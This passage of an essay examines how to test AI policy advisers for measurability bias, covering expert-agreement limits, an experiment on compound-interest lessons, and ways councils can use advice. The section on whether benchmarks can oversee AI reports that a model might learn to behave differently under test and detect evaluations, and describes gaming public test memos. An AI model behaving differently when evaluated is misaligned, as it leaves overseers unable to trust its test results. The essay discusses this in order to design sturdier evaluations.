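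The dataset may also favour modest, well-documented changes, because the researchers kept a recommendation only if the report clearly linked it to specific evidence. One that they kept was for a state to give counties guidance on using a payment code. A proposal to reform how the state funds foster care, argued from general knowledge, would have been less likely to qualify. The better of their two prompts asked for a concise recommendation without context or rationale, which leaves an adviser no room to discuss unmeasured effects. These choices were sensible for a drafting test, but they make a high score weak evidence about measurability bias.

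The experts rated GPT-4o's drafts at about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence, but about 2.5 for agreement with the human recommendation. So a draft could fit the evidence and still differ from the official recommendation. No automatic measure correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, and agreement among the experts was fairly low.

Agreement with experts is a weak standard where experts disagree. An AI that perfectly copied one of the two South Bend homelessness experts would have scored only 20% against the other. Experts may also agree on the facts but not on their importance. In one of Cao and colleagues' comparisons, all seven human raters agreed which answer was more cautious and which more direct, but two preferred the cautious answer and five the direct one. A benchmark could instead ask experts to estimate effects, such as how many people a scheme would house, and let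 the council decide how much each effect matters.

### Better scores without better decisions

Even a carefully designed test can fail to show whether decisions improve. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) demonstrated this with lessons on compound interest. Participants said how much money they would accept today in place of a future payment. The researchers described each payment in two ways, for example as $20 in 72 days, or as the proceeds of $10 invested for 72 days at 1% a day. The two are worth about the same, so any gap between a participant's valuations is a mistake.

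One experiment tested a video lesson, and another tested the same video with practice questions and feedback. Each had a control group that took a lesson on a different subject.

| | Video: control → lesson | Video with practice: control → lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a test | 39% → 68% | 37% → 69% |
| Average valuation of investments, per future dollar | 59 → 73 cents | 60 → 75 cents |
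| Average size of mistake, per future dollar | 24.4 → 22.9 cents | 25.7 → 18.6 cents |

The lessons worked equally well by the usual measures. Participants learned the material and valued investments more highly, which seemed to correct the common tendency to underestimate compound interest. But only the lesson with practice significantly reduced the size of their mistakes. The video alone also raised the valuations of people who already valued investments too highly. The experiments took place four years apart with somewhat different participants, though further analysis suggested that these differences did not explain the result.

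The same thing could happen with a remedy for measurability bias. Suppose an adviser undervalues half of all reforms by 10 units and overvalues the rest by 10. Training that adds 10 units to every reform would correct the first group and double the error in the second, leaving the average error at 10. The adviser would recommend more reforms, and might answer questions about measurability bias very well, but its advice would be no better. A tester should therefore measure how far each valuation is from the right one, as well as whether valuations rise or fall.

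### Getting more from the advice

A council can change how it uses an adviser before such a test is done. It can first ask for a list of options, including untried ones, and then ask for a ranking. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Language models seemed to list structural measures more readily than they chose them, but the tests covered different subjects. The council could check by asking the same question both ways.

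The adviser should also list the important effects that its figures leave out, with a rough size for each and whether it could change the ranking. In Chicago Booth Review's *To Sway Someone’s Decision, Use Numbers*, Chang and colleagues similarly recommend stressing the magnitude of anything a presenter can't quantify. But emphasis alone may not be enough. *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describes an experiment in which drawing attention to the size of the differences between two conference sites did not reduce quantification fixation. Most participants already knew that the differences shown as numbers and as bars were equally large.

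A numerical range may work better than emphasis, since quantification fixation extends to ranges. "Between 0 and 90 people housed" shows the uncertainty and gives the housing scheme a figure to compare with the car park's "25 to 35". The range needs some basis, because one invented to fill a gap would make the memo worse.

Presenting comparable effects in the same form has the most direct support, since the large shifts in the promotion experiment appeared only when the forms differed. If nobody can defend a number for one option, the council can ask for both effects to be described in words, with a key defining the terms, and keep the exact figures in an appendix. This evidence comes from people, so it bears on how officials read the advice but doesn't show whether the same rule improves a model's own reasoning.

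Officials also need to be free to depart from the advice when they know something it doesn't take into account, such as that the owner of an empty building is about to sell. Honig's work on aid projects suggests that officials' own judgement matters most where conditions are unpredictable, but his evidence is correlational and involves no AI. Officials might also cite local knowledge to justify doing what they usually do. To guard against this, they could write down their reasons for each departure before they know the result. After several years, the council could check whether the departures tended to help.

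### Can benchmarks oversee AI?

Developers could optimise their models for a benchmark of measurability bias, as they can for any other measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that much of AI oversight has this weakness. When benchmark results feed into training, a model can become better at the test without becoming safer or more useful. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. It argues that a language model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. There is already evidence that leading models can sometimes detect evaluations.

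They recommend using several measures instead of a single score, giving each benchmark an expiry date, and having independent reviewers check whether the benchmark still tracks what it was meant to. For some decisions, they would replace a target with a regular review in which engineers, outside researchers and the people affected ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure.

Human judgement has biases too, and without a test nobody may notice them. A review panel prone to quantification fixation could spend years favouring programmes that come with figures. In the experiments, this bias persisted even with money at stake. Gasser and colleagues also go too far in treating the decay of every benchmark as inevitable. They give good examples of benchmark questions leaking into training data, but how quickly a test loses its value depends on how easily someone can raise the score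 without doing the real task. Indian teachers found it hard to raise scores this way when their pupils' exams included unfamiliar questions.

The crossed test would be easy to game if its memos were public and all looked alike. A developer could train a model to ignore the difference between "30 people" and "moderate" in those memos without changing its advice about a real budget. Testers could keep most of the scenarios private, write new ones each year in the style of real council papers, and compare results on the public and private sets. If a bias disappeared only from the public set, that would suggest the model had learned to handle the public memos specifically.
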